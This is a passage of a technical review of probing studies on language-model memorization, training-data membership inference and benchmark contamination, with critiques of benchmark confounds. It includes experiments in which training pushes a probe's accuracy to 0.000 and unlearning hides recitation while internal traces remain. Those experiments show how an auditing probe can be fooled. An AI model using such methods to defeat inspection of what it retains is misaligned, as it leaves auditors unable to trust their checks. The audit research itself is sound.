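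Two of Rupa and Andy's experiments provide some evidence against the simpler explanation, that the probe responds to ease of prediction. In one, they fine-tuned Pythia-70M on the sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492" until the model predicted it almost perfectly, with an average log-probability of −0.007. They then applied a probe trained on the naturally memorized passages. If the simpler explanation were right, the probe should have classified this sentence easily, but its accuracy was 0.500 at every depth except depth 1, where it was 0.521.

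The researchers conclude that text learned quickly in fine-tuning leaves a different trace from text memorized in pretraining. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the test pairs the sentence with a decoy that differs only in its last few tokens. A probe would score 0.500 whether it labelled both as memorized or both as novel. Most of the decoy is as easy to predict as the real sentence, so the probe may have labelled both as memorized.

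Rupa and Andy also fine-tuned the model on five such sentences at once and ran the leave-one-out test on them. The probes' accuracy was only 0.514, while the control for differences in wording reached 0.683. The probes did not detect anything the five sentences shared, which is at least consistent with Rupa and Andy's conclusion.

The other experiment uses the toy networks. Rupa and Andy trained the network that had memorized the nine continuations to imitate the predictions of the one that had not. Afterwards, it gave a memorized continuation a probability of only about 0.00003. A newly fitted probe still separated the memorized openings from the controls with an accuracy of 0.922, compared with 0.661 for the network it was imitating. Current ease of prediction cannot explain that result, which is the clearest sign that the probe can detect something other than the model's confidence. However,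 the earlier ease of prediction may have left a trace that remained after the training, and a network with a vocabulary of 43 characters is very different from Mistral-7B.

### Removing the probe's direction

The model may be able to recite without whatever the probe detects. As described earlier, Pythia-70M kept reciting after Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the residual stream at depth 4 alone, although this reduced the gap there from 0.643 to 0.161.

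The removal was probably more complete than the remaining gap of 0.161 suggests. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the original gap of 0.643 means accuracy on the paraphrase control was at most 0.357. If the edit did not change accuracy on the control, accuracy on memorized passages fell to at most 0.518, which is about chance.

The average log-probability of the seven passages fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), compared with 0.025 for other text. These changes are small for a single token but add up over a passage. A drop of 0.116 on each of 50 tokens makes the full passage about 330 times less likely to appear when a program samples at random. Under greedy decoding, the drop may make no difference, since the same tokens can still rank first.

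Later layers rebuilt the signal, partly at depth 5 and more strongly at depth 6, so the mean gap over all layers fell only from 0.323 to 0.193. Even at one depth, the signal spans more than one direction. Rupa and Andy had to remove four directions to bring the accuracy of newly fitted probes below 0.55 at depths 4 to 6.

An earlier version of their paper describes a more thorough test that removed six directions at all six depths. Afterwards, no newly fitted probe scored above 0.52, and the log-probability of the opening of the Apache licence fell by 0.39. If that figure is per token, like the others, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 61% to 41%. The model would still predict the licence much better than it predicts ordinary text, but it might no longer recite a long stretch of the licence. The edit also did some general damage, lowering accuracy on BoolQ, a set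 of yes-or-no questions, by 9.4 percentage points.

The earlier version also compares the probe's direction with a random one. Adding eight units of the probe's direction at depth 4 lowered the log-probability of memorized text by 4.2 nats per token, compared with 2.3 for the random direction. But the probe's direction also worsened predictions on ordinary text more than the random direction did, so the comparison is not evidence that it has a special role in recitation.

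Together, these experiments make it likely that Pythia-70M can recite while making little use of the directions that a linear probe reads. Rupa and Andy go further and conclude that recitation and the signal the probe reads occupy separable directions. The evidence for that is weaker, because a linear probe detects only what a weighted sum of activations can capture, and the model may use the same information in another form.

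A probe can also still detect memorized passages after the model has been trained to stop reciting them. Four published unlearning methods, which train a model to stop producing a text, lowered the log-probability of the memorized passages in Pythia-70M by between 0.02 and 62 nats per token. The probe's accuracy at depth 6 was 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 afterward. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern for hazardous biology knowledge in Qwen3-8B, where standard unlearning methods made the model's answers worse but left probe accuracy in the middle layers at about 67–68%.

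### Accuracy below chance

Rupa and Andy also trained Pythia-70M with their own method, probe-geometry alignment. At each depth, it penalizes the difference between a memorized passage and its control along the probe's direction. The direction shifts as the model changes, so they refit the probe every 25 steps.

After this training, a new leave-one-out probe at depth 6 had an accuracy of 0.000. If the information were gone, the probe would be guessing and would be right about half the time. Instead, it got every label wrong, so reversing its answers would make them all correct. An auditor who took low accuracy as a sign of deletion would have mistakenly recorded a complete success. To avoid this mistake, Rupa and Andy report max(acc, 1 − acc), where acc is the accuracy, which turns 0.000 into 1.000.

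The correction also inflates the score of a probe that performs at chance. Suppose a probe gets each of seven passages entirely right or entirely wrong, as if by coin toss. Its accuracy averages 0.5, but its corrected accuracy averages 0.656, because a result of two out of seven, for example, now counts as five. With thirty passages, the corrected average is 0.572. For this reason, Rupa and Andy calculate the gap from uncorrected accuracies in their small pools and correct both terms only in the pool of 30.

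Choosing the best of several depths raises the figure again. With shuffled labels on Pythia-70M, the highest corrected accuracy from depths 2 to 6 was about 0.929 or higher in one shuffling in twenty. The readings after unlearning come from a single depth, so that threshold is too strict for them. Even so, with only 14 passages, scores of 0.857 (12 correct) and 0.929 (13 correct) are weaker evidence of surviving memorization than they appear.

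A leave-one-out probe can also get every passage wrong when the passages have nothing in common. Suppose three memorized passages differ from their controls by +2, +1 and −3 along some direction. A simple probe that learns the sign of the average difference from +2 and +1 will predict a positive difference and be wrong about −3. If it learns from +2 and −3, it will predict a negative difference and be wrong about +1. The probe is wrong every time because the three numbers sum to zero, so the one left out always has the opposite sign to the sum of the other two.

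Probe-geometry alignment pushes the differences towards zero, so the remaining differences could easily balance like this. The same arithmetic might explain why the paraphrase control fell to 0.357 or lower at depth 4. If it explains the 0.000, reversing the probe would recover the labels of the passages used in the alignment but would do no better than guessing on other memorized passages. If the shared signal instead survived and changed sign, as Rupa and Andy interpret the result, the reversed probe would work on both. Testing the reversed probe on memorized passages that weren't used in the alignment would show which explanation is right.

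## Probes trained to separate seen from unseen documents

Publishers and privacy auditors often want to know whether a document was in a model's training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. Membership should be harder to detect than memorized text, because a model may keep almost nothing of a document's wording after training on it once. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test, greedy decoding reproduced only 0.74% of the fifty-token passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on. A probe that recognised those passages perfectly and guessed at random on all others would have an AUC of 0.504 for membership. To do better, a probe has to detect signs of training in passages the model can't reproduce.

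The seen or unseen label applies to a whole document, so membership probes give one score per text rather than one per token. A model may also have learned a text labeled unseen from near-copies in its training data.

### Labels from a fine-tuned copy

Most developers don't publish their training data, so an auditor rarely has certain examples of members. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, make their own. They

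1. collect texts that the model cannot have trained on, either by taking texts published after its release or by asking ChatGPT to imitate the texts they want to test;
2. label a random half of them "member" and the other half "non-member";
3. fine-tune a copy of the model on the member half;
4. run both halves through the copy and train a linear probe on one layer's activations at the last token; and
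5. apply the probe to the original model, using the texts whose membership is in question.

The main strength of this method is the random split. The two halves differ in date, topic and style only by chance, so on new texts from the same source the probe can succeed only by detecting an effect of the fine-tuning. The training sets contain only 100 or 200 texts, and 200 worked best in a comparison of sizes from 50 to 1,000. The fine-tuning is also light. Liu and colleagues put all the member texts into one batch and go through it twice, so the copy is updated only twice.

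The last step transfers the probe directly between two closely related models. This is unavoidable because the original model has trained on neither half, so its activations contain no difference between seen and unseen text for a probe to learn. The method therefore assumes that two updates at the end of training leave the same kind of trace as training on one document among billions in pretraining. Rupa and Andy tried a transfer in the opposite direction, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the result was inconclusive.

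Each text goes into a template that asks whether the statement is correct and ends with "Answer:", so the last token is always the same. With TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion weights, the template raised the AUC on one benchmark from 0.543 to 0.592. This was the best of eight templates, which averaged 0.579. The paper's main results reuse the 0.592, so they are slightly inflated.

### Results on two benchmarks

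Liu and colleagues tested the probe on WikiMIA, which consists of short extracts from Wikipedia pages about events, and on ArxivMIA, their own collection of abstracts from computer science and mathematics papers. The table gives the AUCs.

| Method | WikiMIA, Pythia 2.8B | WikiMIA, OPT 6.7B | ArxivMIA, TinyLLaMA 1.1B | ArxivMIA, OpenLLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on real texts | 0.698 | 0.681 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
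| Probe trained on ChatGPT's texts | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.592 | 0.603 |
| Loss | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.451 | 0.491 |
| Loss compared with altered copies | 0.621 | 0.585 | 0.548 | 0.554 |
| Loss compared with a smaller model | 0.655 | 0.658 | – | 0.559 |

Each altered copy has one word replaced. The smaller model was trained on the same data as the target, so it does not meet Zhang and colleagues' need for a reference model with less exposure to the texts.

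The probes have the highest AUC in every column, but their lead over the best baseline is at most 0.044. The WikiMIA test set had about 540 texts, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.02. The probes would also be of little help to someone who has to avoid false accusations, which the AUC does not show. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen texts, they identified between 7% and 20% of the seen texts.

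Another test used a model with 1.4 billion weights whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions into its training data. The AUC was 0.540 for PubMedQA, a set of medical questions that the model had seen once, and 0.519 for CommonsenseQA, which it had seen twice. The best baselines scored 0.530 and 0.500. With 1,600 test questions, an AUC of 0.519 is only 1.3 standard errors above guessing. The two sets differ in too many ways to show whether seeing a question twice makes it easier to detect.

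The researchers also trained probes for TinyLLaMA on one domain and tested them on the other.

| Training texts resemble | AUC on WikiMIA | AUC on ArxivMIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.743 | 0.518 |
| ArxivMIA | 0.732 | 0.571 |

Liu and colleagues list the need for separate training data in each domain among the method's limitations. On ArxivMIA, switching to a probe trained on the other domain removes about three quarters of the advantage over guessing. On WikiMIA, it removes less than a twentieth. They reasonably take this difference as a sign that ArxivMIA is the harder benchmark, but that doesn't explain what makes WikiMIA so much easier. It is not obvious why a probe trained on scientific abstracts would do well on Wikipedia events, unless the seen and unseen Wikipedia texts differ in some way that is easy to detect.

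### Old members and new non-members

The members in WikiMIA come from pages about events before 2017, and the non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. This makes the labels reliable for any model trained in between, but a detector can also score well by recognising the date.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested on eight published benchmarks how well detectors could identify training-set members without using a language model. For WikiMIA, their simplest detector extracted every date from a text and labelled the text a member if the latest date was before 2023. It identified 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published method that used a model. A classifier based only on which words occurred in the text identified 94.7%.

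The blind detectors beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks, including some whose makers had tried to remove the date gap. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline. Another used only books from 1850 to 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added the non-members to its collection later than the members. Links in the later prefaces ended in ".html" instead of ".htm", and this and similar traces were enough to identify 55.1% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

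Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations reveal nothing about what a model has retained of its training data. That is somewhat too strong for Liu and colleagues' probe, which trains on random halves of new text, so its training labels can't teach it to tell old texts from new ones. On WikiMIA, it identified only 10% to 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far fewer than the word classifier, so it evidently makes poor use of the difference in dates.

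The probe may still benefit from the date differences. A model trained up to 2020 has probably read many documents about a football tournament in 2014 and none about one in 2023. If fine-tuning on a text makes its subject more familiar to the copy, the probe may learn to respond to familiarity in general. It would then score a page about the 2014 tournament higher even if that page had never been in the training data. Liu and colleagues also chose the layer and the learning rate on a fifth of each benchmark, where the labels follow the dates, which favours settings that make the probe respond to the date.

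ArxivMIA was not among the eight benchmarks, but it has the same design. Its members come from a collection that ends in early 2023 and its non-members from 2024. The loss results in the table above are independent evidence that the two groups differ. On TinyLLaMA, loss has an AUC of 0.451, which means that the model tends to predict the new abstracts better than the ones it trained on, and training on the old abstracts can't have caused that.

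The date objection therefore affects all of Liu and colleagues' results on WikiMIA and ArxivMIA, including the transfer between them. It does not affect the AUCs of 0.540 and 0.519, because the members and non-members in that test come from the same sets of questions. Both AUCs are lower than any the probe achieved on WikiMIA or ArxivMIA when trained on texts from the matching domain, though the low exposure probably contributed to the difference.

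### A membership probe at every layer

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, don't use the copy. At each layer, they average the activations over all the tokens of a text and train a classifier to predict the benchmark's own membership label from the average. They call the classifiers linear probes but implement them as small neural networks, so their results don't show that a weighted sum would be enough to predict membership.

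Critics fairly object that a fine-tuned copy may not behave like the original model. Their other objection, that the copy sees some pretraining texts twice, is mistaken because Liu and colleagues fine-tune only on texts that the model has not seen. Training on the benchmark's labels has a worse problem, because if the members are older than the non-members, the probe can learn to recognise the date directly.

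On WikiMIA, the probe on the best layer had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.987 for the blind word classifier, so the model's activations added almost nothing measurable to the information in the words. The probe's lead was larger on a benchmark of Wikipedia pages from before and after the Pile's cut-off, at 0.93 against 0.80, but this does not show that the probe detected membership. A large language model's activations contain far more information about a text's subject than a list of its words does, so a classifier that uses them should also be better at guessing the text's date.

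The more informative results come from MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile. The Pile has an official test set that was held back from training, so members and non-members come from the same sources and the same period. A held-back document may still share long stretches with a training document, so MIMIR excludes non-members that overlap too much. A mild filter allows up to 80% of a non-member's 13-token sequences to occur in the training data, and a strict filter allows up to 20% of its 7-token sequences. The table gives the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on deduplicated data. Each baseline figure is the best of four methods that use only the model's output.

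| Source | Baseline, mild filter | Probe, mild filter | Baseline, strict filter | Probe, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.677 | 0.690 |
| GitHub | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| PubMed | 0.559 | 0.580 | 0.792 | 0.980 |
| Web pages | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.644 | 0.660 |
| arXiv | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.927 | 0.950 |
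| Hacker News | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.604 | 0.690 |

With the mild filter, AUC is between 0.57 and 0.60 for six of the seven sources, compared with 0.99 for the same model on WikiMIA-style benchmarks. GitHub is the exception, probably because code is so repetitive that even the mild filter removes many ordinary non-members and leaves unusual ones.

The strict filter removes non-members with common phrasing but isn't applied to the members. The two groups then differ in style, and both the probe and the best baseline score higher on every source. The 0.98 for PubMed is therefore no better evidence of membership than the 0.99 for WikiMIA, even though PubMed has no date gap.

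Even the figures of 0.57 to 0.60 are probably a little too high. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues train on 80% of each dataset and report the highest AUC that any layer reaches on the remaining 20%, which they use for validation. Each run has only about 400 validation texts, and Pythia 12B has 36 layers, so a probe that guessed at every layer would still have a best-layer AUC of perhaps 0.52 to 0.54, averaged over three runs. A shuffled-label control like Rupa and Andy's would have measured this effect directly. The remaining signal is weak but looks real, because it appears in every source.

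The probes also peak at different depths on the two kinds of benchmark. Across the Pythia models, the best results begin around layers 3 to 5 on benchmarks with a date gap, and come at around layer 10 and layers 15 to 18 on MIMIR. Good results in early layers would be expected if the date-gap probes mostly recognise the topics and vocabulary of a period.

### Familiar subjects and familiar texts

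An experimenter who controls a model's training can directly test the distinction between knowing a subject and having seen a text. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They gave each of the 16,000 people a random alias such as "sjdhf", so the model could not know anything about them beforehand. The six sets differed only in when the model trained on them.

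They then asked the model a question it had not seen, such as what "sjdhf" means, and trained linear probes to predict from its activations whether the alias came from an early set or a late one. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the rest, where it distinguished the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and more varied sentences, accuracy was about 80%.

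Accuracy fell to 50% when the model had trained on all six sets mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, and when the probe's labels were shuffled. In separate tests, the researchers matched early and late examples on statistics of the activations and of the model's confidence, thirteen in all, and most of the accuracy remained. This is stronger evidence than any of the memorization studies provides that a probe isn't merely tracking how easy the text is to predict. Dates can't explain the result either, since the order of the sets was arbitrary.

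The probe mainly detects how recently the model learned about a person. The evidence that it detects when the model saw a particular text is much weaker. In a separate experiment, every alias appeared in both of two training stages, with different questions in each, and the probe identified the stage of a given question with only about 60% accuracy. After 30 further passes over mixed data, this signal disappeared, while accuracy for aliases was still about 63%. Detecting document membership is closer to identifying a question's stage, so a modest AUC on MIMIR is to be expected.

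The experiments also suggest why a probe trained on a fine-tuned copy might transfer poorly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the aliases fall roughly along a line in the activations, from never seen, through seen long ago, to seen recently. Along the direction that best separated early from late sets, the oldest set eventually became indistinguishable from sets the model had not yet seen, although another direction still separated them. Liu and colleagues' probe learns to distinguish texts used in the last two updates from texts the model has never seen. If it uses a similar direction, it may label documents from early in pretraining as unseen.

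### Benchmarks built to avoid the date gap

Some later work has tried to test activations on texts from a single period. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, built a benchmark from news articles all from August 2017. The members are original articles. To make non-members, they translated other articles into French and back, masked 15% of the tokens and had another model fill the gaps, or had a model rewrite the articles.

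The detector uses MLP neurons, counting a neuron as active on a text if its output exceeds 1. It runs the model on 100 known members and 100 known non-members. A neuron is a "member" neuron if it is active on more than 1.5 times as many members as non-members, and a "non-member" neuron if the reverse is true. To score a new text, the detector uses the ten layers where the numbers of member and non-member neurons are most unequal. It computes the share of member neurons the text activates in each layer, averages these shares, and divides the result by the same average for non-member neurons.

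On Pythia 2.8B and OPT 6.7B, this detector had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.997 on the news articles, while Liu and colleagues' probe had 0.65 to 0.91. The alterations can account for these figures, though the date gap can't. Only the non-members were altered by a program, so the neurons may be responding to machine-altered prose. Das and colleagues found the same flaw in a benchmark of image captions, where the non-members were translations and lacked some characters that the translation program never produced. Tang and colleagues' own results support this explanation, since the same detector had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.76 on WikiMIA and ArxivMIA, whose texts are unaltered. To settle the question, one could run the detector on news articles that the model has never seen, half of them altered. If it still separates the two halves, it is detecting the alterations.

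*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights instead of activations. Its classifier takes measures of how attention patterns change between consecutive layers and how much they shift when the experimenters drop or replace tokens or put another text in front. On WikiMIA, it reached AUCs of up to 0.997, which the date gap could explain. On MIMIR, with Pythia 6.9B, its AUC ranged from 0.71 on web pages to 1.00 on GitHub and the mathematics exercises.

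These are the highest figures for any method on MIMIR, but they probably come from strictly filtered texts. The simplest baseline in the same comparison uses only loss, which measures how well the model predicts a text, and has an AUC of 0.88 on GitHub and 0.86 on the mathematics exercises. In Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues' results for Pythia 12B, loss had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.92 on these sources with the strict filter, but only 0.68 and 0.49 with the mild one. Zaree and colleagues' classifier trains on four fifths of the labelled texts, so it can learn any difference in style that the filter creates. Its gain on web pages is harder to explain by filtering, because the baseline's AUC there was only 0.54.

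The older benchmarks remain in use. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (September 2026) evaluates its method on WikiMIA, its newer version WikiMIA-25, and MIMIR. Das and colleagues recommend random splits instead, such as the Pile's test set or the DataComp-LM collection, whose makers trained models on random samples from a much larger pool. If a developer filters the training sample, the experimenter has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

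Where no random split exists, a second model can serve as the control. For models that work on tables of data, *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the whole test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. It keeps the original membership labels and counts only the accuracy above the blind model's as evidence of membership. The same check would suit a probe. If a probe had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA with the target model and 0.98 with a model that had trained on neither group of pages, almost all of its success would come from differences between the two groups of texts. The blind model would need to be about as capable as the target, since a weaker one would represent dates and topics less well, and the target's resulting lead would look like evidence of membership.

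## Which layers carry the signal

The probes described so far read activations at different depths, and some studies tried every layer. The table compares the depths at which the probes worked best, where depth is the share of the model's layers that have already run. For example, Slonski counts layers from 0, so a reading after layer 3 of a 16-layer model comes after 4 layers, at a depth of 0.25.

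| Study | Model | Labels | Activations | Best depth | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slonski | Pythia 1B | One neuron's value on web text | Residual stream | 0.25 onward | Steep rise, then flat near 100% |
| Slonski | Pythia 1B | Hand-labelled tokens | Single MLP neuron | 0.69 | 99% at the best layer |
| Rupa and Andy | Pythia-70M | Eight passages and paraphrases | Residual stream, last token | 1.00 | Gap of 0.430 at layer 4, 0.537 at layer 6 |
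| Rupa and Andy | Pythia-70M | Seven passages and paraphrases | Residual stream, last token | 0.67 | Gap of 0.643 at layer 4, 0.241 at layer 6 |
| Rupa and Andy | Pythia-70M | 30 Pile documents and controls | Residual stream | 0.50 | Largest gap 0.413 |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | Larger Pythia models | Membership, with a date gap | Residual stream, averaged over tokens | About 0.1–0.2 | Good results from layers 3–5 |
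| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | Larger Pythia models | Membership, MIMIR | Residual stream, averaged over tokens | About 0.4–0.75 | Peaks near layer 10 and at layers 15–18 |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Membership, both kinds | Residual stream, averaged over tokens | About 0.8 | Peaks near layers 10 and 25 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Several, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | Texts used to fine-tune a copy | Residual stream, last token | Selected on validation data | One selected layer |

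The layer where the probe works best varies even within one model. In Pythia-70M, it moved from the last layer to the fourth and then to the third as Rupa and Andy changed the passages. With only seven or eight passages, a probe's failure on one of them can change which layer looks best. The best layer also varied between Pythia models of different sizes, and Rupa and Andy conclude that the signal has no fixed position in the architecture. However, in all three architectures they tested, the probe worked on new passages from the middle layers onward.

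The fractions for the membership probes are rough because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues averaged results by layer number across models of different depths. Layer 10 is close to the end of Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers, but less than a third of the way through the 12B model, which has 36. The team also normalized the AUCs before averaging, so their charts show where the peaks are but not how steep they are.

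### Wording in the early layers

The first layers work mostly with the current token and its close neighbours, so a probe there can score well by learning which words are common in famous texts. Slonski's test on the opening tokens of speeches shows how large this effect is. The table gives the average memorization score, from 0 (novel) to 100 (memorized).

| Speech | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
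|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 64.2 | 79.9 | 82.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Novel | 53.9 | 32.3 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Novel, introduced as "a very famous speech" | 67.6 | 61.6 | 53.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |

On web text, accuracy is already very high at layer 3. Novel speeches still score 32 at that layer, and calling them famous nearly doubles the score. The two kinds of speech separate almost completely only by layer 9. The speeches are harder partly because their opening tokens have little context, and partly because they all belong to one genre, which removes a clue the probe could use on web text.

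Adding one word to the prompt can change the scores at early layers. When Slonski introduced a novel speech with "Here is a random text" instead of "Here is a text", the score at layer 3 fell from 46.1 to 33.3. The score at layer 9 was 0.1 in both cases.

Rupa and Andy's untrained network also had its largest gap after the first layer, so a high score at that layer is not evidence of memorization until researchers compare it with the score from an untrained copy of the model.

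A membership probe that works best in deeper layers does not show that its benchmark is free of flaws, such as members that are older than the non-members. The Pythia probes did well in early layers on benchmarks with this age gap, so an early peak might be a sign of it. But the GPT-Neo probes worked best in deeper layers whether or not the benchmark had the gap.

### Confidence in the late layers

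Near the end of the network, the residual stream has to determine the next token, so a probe on the last layer can read the model's confidence almost directly, as Chen and colleagues' classifier could. Recited text usually has one strongly favoured token at each position, so a probe could pass many tests by detecting confidence alone.

In Pythia 1B, the change from enriching the context to predicting the next token seems to come at about layer 11, according to Slonski. The number of residual-stream units that separate repeated text from other text jumps there. The best single neurons for detecting memorization are in layer 10. These results come from one model, but they are a reason to try layers before the transition and to compare any probe on later layers with a classifier that receives only the loss.

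Confidence may also have helped the probe in Rupa and Andy's eight-passage pool, which peaked at the last layer, because they had chosen those passages for their high probability. However, they chose the seven-passage pool in the same way, and its gap at the last layer was well under half of its peak, a pattern that confidence alone would not produce.

### MLP neurons and the residual stream

Slonski attributes the MLP neurons' success at separating memorized from novel tokens partly to the model's architecture. A unit of the residual stream carries whatever earlier layers have added to it, and later layers also use it. An MLP neuron's value stays inside its own layer, so training can give the neuron a narrower role.

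This advantage matters most when reading a single unit. A trained probe combines all the units, and a linear probe on the residual stream can closely reproduce the weighted sum that feeds any neuron in the next MLP. The neurons add something only where their non-linear function reveals a pattern that a weighted sum of the stream would miss. Slonski trained probes on every type of activation, but accuracy was near 100%, so any difference between the types would hardly show.

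Membership results also don't establish whether neurons or the residual stream carry the stronger signal. Tang and colleagues' neuron-counting detector and Liu, Zhu and colleagues' residual-stream probe had broadly similar AUCs on WikiMIA and ArxivMIA, but the studies used different models and methods, and the date gap between members and non-members affects both.

A small training set is a practical reason to probe the residual stream rather than a layer's MLP neurons. In Pythia 1B, a linear probe on the neurons has four times as many weights as one on the stream, so it has more room to overfit.

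### Where the model retrieves the text

A probe finds where information is readable, which may not be where the model retrieves a memorized text. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied retrieval in an early paper, *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They used idioms because the last word is often hard to guess without knowing the phrase. They converted the residual stream at each layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. On memorized idioms, the early layers moved the predicted word to the top of the ranking, and the upper layers then raised its probability.

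In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) also found signs of memorization in the low layers, this time for whole paragraphs. They computed the gradient of the loss for each weight in a small GPT-Neo model. In the lower layers, the gradients were larger for memorized paragraphs than for others. One attention head in a low layer was especially involved. It attended mostly to rare tokens, which is plausible because rare words identify a document better than common ones do. However, Dentan and colleagues found that the study's samples were largely code, so it was unclear whether the result held for ordinary prose.

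Huang and colleagues, also in 2024, concluded that recitation starts from a state that is distributed across the model and encodes high-level features of the prompt, not from a single trigger. When they changed the family's name from Dursley to Weasley in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model departed from the original text and wrote that the couple were expecting their first child. It also departed from the original when they kept the name but replaced "proud" with "glad". Recitation in this example therefore depended on both words.

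Later work confirmed the importance of the low layers and narrowed the claim about a single head. Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and excluded code and repeating sequences, which answers part of the objection to the earlier samples. For each model, they selected 32 memorized sequences with more than five copies in the training data, 32 with at most five, and controls with similar numbers of copies. They used saved checkpoints to estimate how training on each sequence would change its loss and which layers would contribute to that change.

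One of their measures, self-alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the weight change that a sequence produces in training and the direction that lowers its loss fastest. It is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. For most of Pythia 1B's training, self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized sequences with many copies, about 0.25 for those with few, and about 0.18 for the controls. The lower layers contributed the most.

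To test the location directly, Eichin and colleagues set the weights with the most influence on memorization to zero. Removing a very small share of them stopped Pythia 1B from reciting the sampled sequences, while the loss on the controls changed by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion weights, intervening on one attention head was enough. This agrees with the earlier result on GPT-Neo and extends it to natural-language text, but not to the larger models. They also found contributions throughout the network, with peaks in certain regions, so their results are compatible with a distributed trigger.

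### Early answers on contaminated benchmarks

The idea that memorized answers appear in early layers has also led to a detector for contaminated benchmarks, whose questions were in the model's training data. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MemLens*, tested it with three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with numerical answers, so their label marks a memorized answer rather than a recited passage.

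One contamination detection method applies the logit lens at the first token of the answer and keeps only the probabilities of the ten digits. At each layer, it records these probabilities, the highest of them and the entropy, which gives 12 numbers. It also records how much each number changed from the previous layer. A small convolutional network then classifies the whole sequence of layers as contaminated or clean.

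On contaminated problems, one digit tended to dominate within the first ten layers, while on clean problems a leading digit emerged later and more gradually. These averages include only problems that the detector classified correctly, so they show the pattern at its clearest. He and colleagues call it an oversimplification to say that the model settles early on the right digit, because several digits often remain in competition and the one that dominates early may be wrong.

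On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector using all layers flagged 95.6% of the contaminated problems and 5.6% of the clean ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged 95.7% and 12.8%. The table gives F1 scores for the classifier when retrained on part of the network to test how much the early layers contribute.

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| First half | 81.4% | 75.8% |
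| All | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| None, with every problem flagged | About 68% | About 57% |

The last row is a baseline implied by the detection rates, assuming the test problems were the same throughout. On Qwen2.5-7B, a probe using the first third of the layers barely outperformed flagging everything, although He et al. describe this result as evidence of strong early cues. Most of the useful signal came from later layers or from the change between early and late layers.

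A detector could also partly respond to how easy a problem is. The contaminated problems came from older benchmarks, and He and colleagues kept only those that the model answered correctly. The clean problems came from other benchmarks and were kept whether or not the model answered them correctly. For Llama, they counted Math500 as clean because it came out later, but its problems belong to a dataset published in 2021, three years before the model.

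Two further tests by He and colleagues make it less likely that the detector only recognises the source of a problem. In the first, detection of the contaminated problems on Qwen2.5-7B fell to 63.1% after rephrasing and to 20.0% after translation into French, although the answers were the same. In the second, they fine-tuned a model on clean problems for 32 passes, which raised the share the detector flagged from 2.2% to as much as 45.1% and the share the model answered correctly from 17.8% to 78.5%. Since the problems had not changed, the detector was responding to an effect of training. That effect could still be greater confidence, and the detector missed more than half of the problems the model had just trained on.

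### Reading, storing and intervening

Retrieval seems to begin in low layers, while most probes of recitation are most accurate at middle or later layers. Both can be true because the residual stream is a running total of what the layers add. Suppose that, during recitation, each of the first four layers of a six-layer model adds 1 along some direction, the fifth adds nothing, and the sixth subtracts 2. The totals after each layer are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 2. If background noise is the same at every layer, a probe would be most accurate after the fourth or fifth layer, even though the fifth adds nothing and the first adds as much as the fourth.

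A probe can also read the signal after the part of the network that produces the text is disabled. Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer network to recite one sentence and traced the recitation to one of its 32 attention heads. Editing only that head reduced the probability of the sentence from 1.000 to 0.00013, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution that intervening at the layer with the strongest probe statistic does not necessarily give the best balance between suppressing recitation and preserving the model's other abilities. They plot the probe statistics by layer for Qwen3-0.6B but do not compare them with the suppression achieved at each layer, so this is more advice than a measured result. In their main experiments on Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, they intervene at layer 18 of 32.

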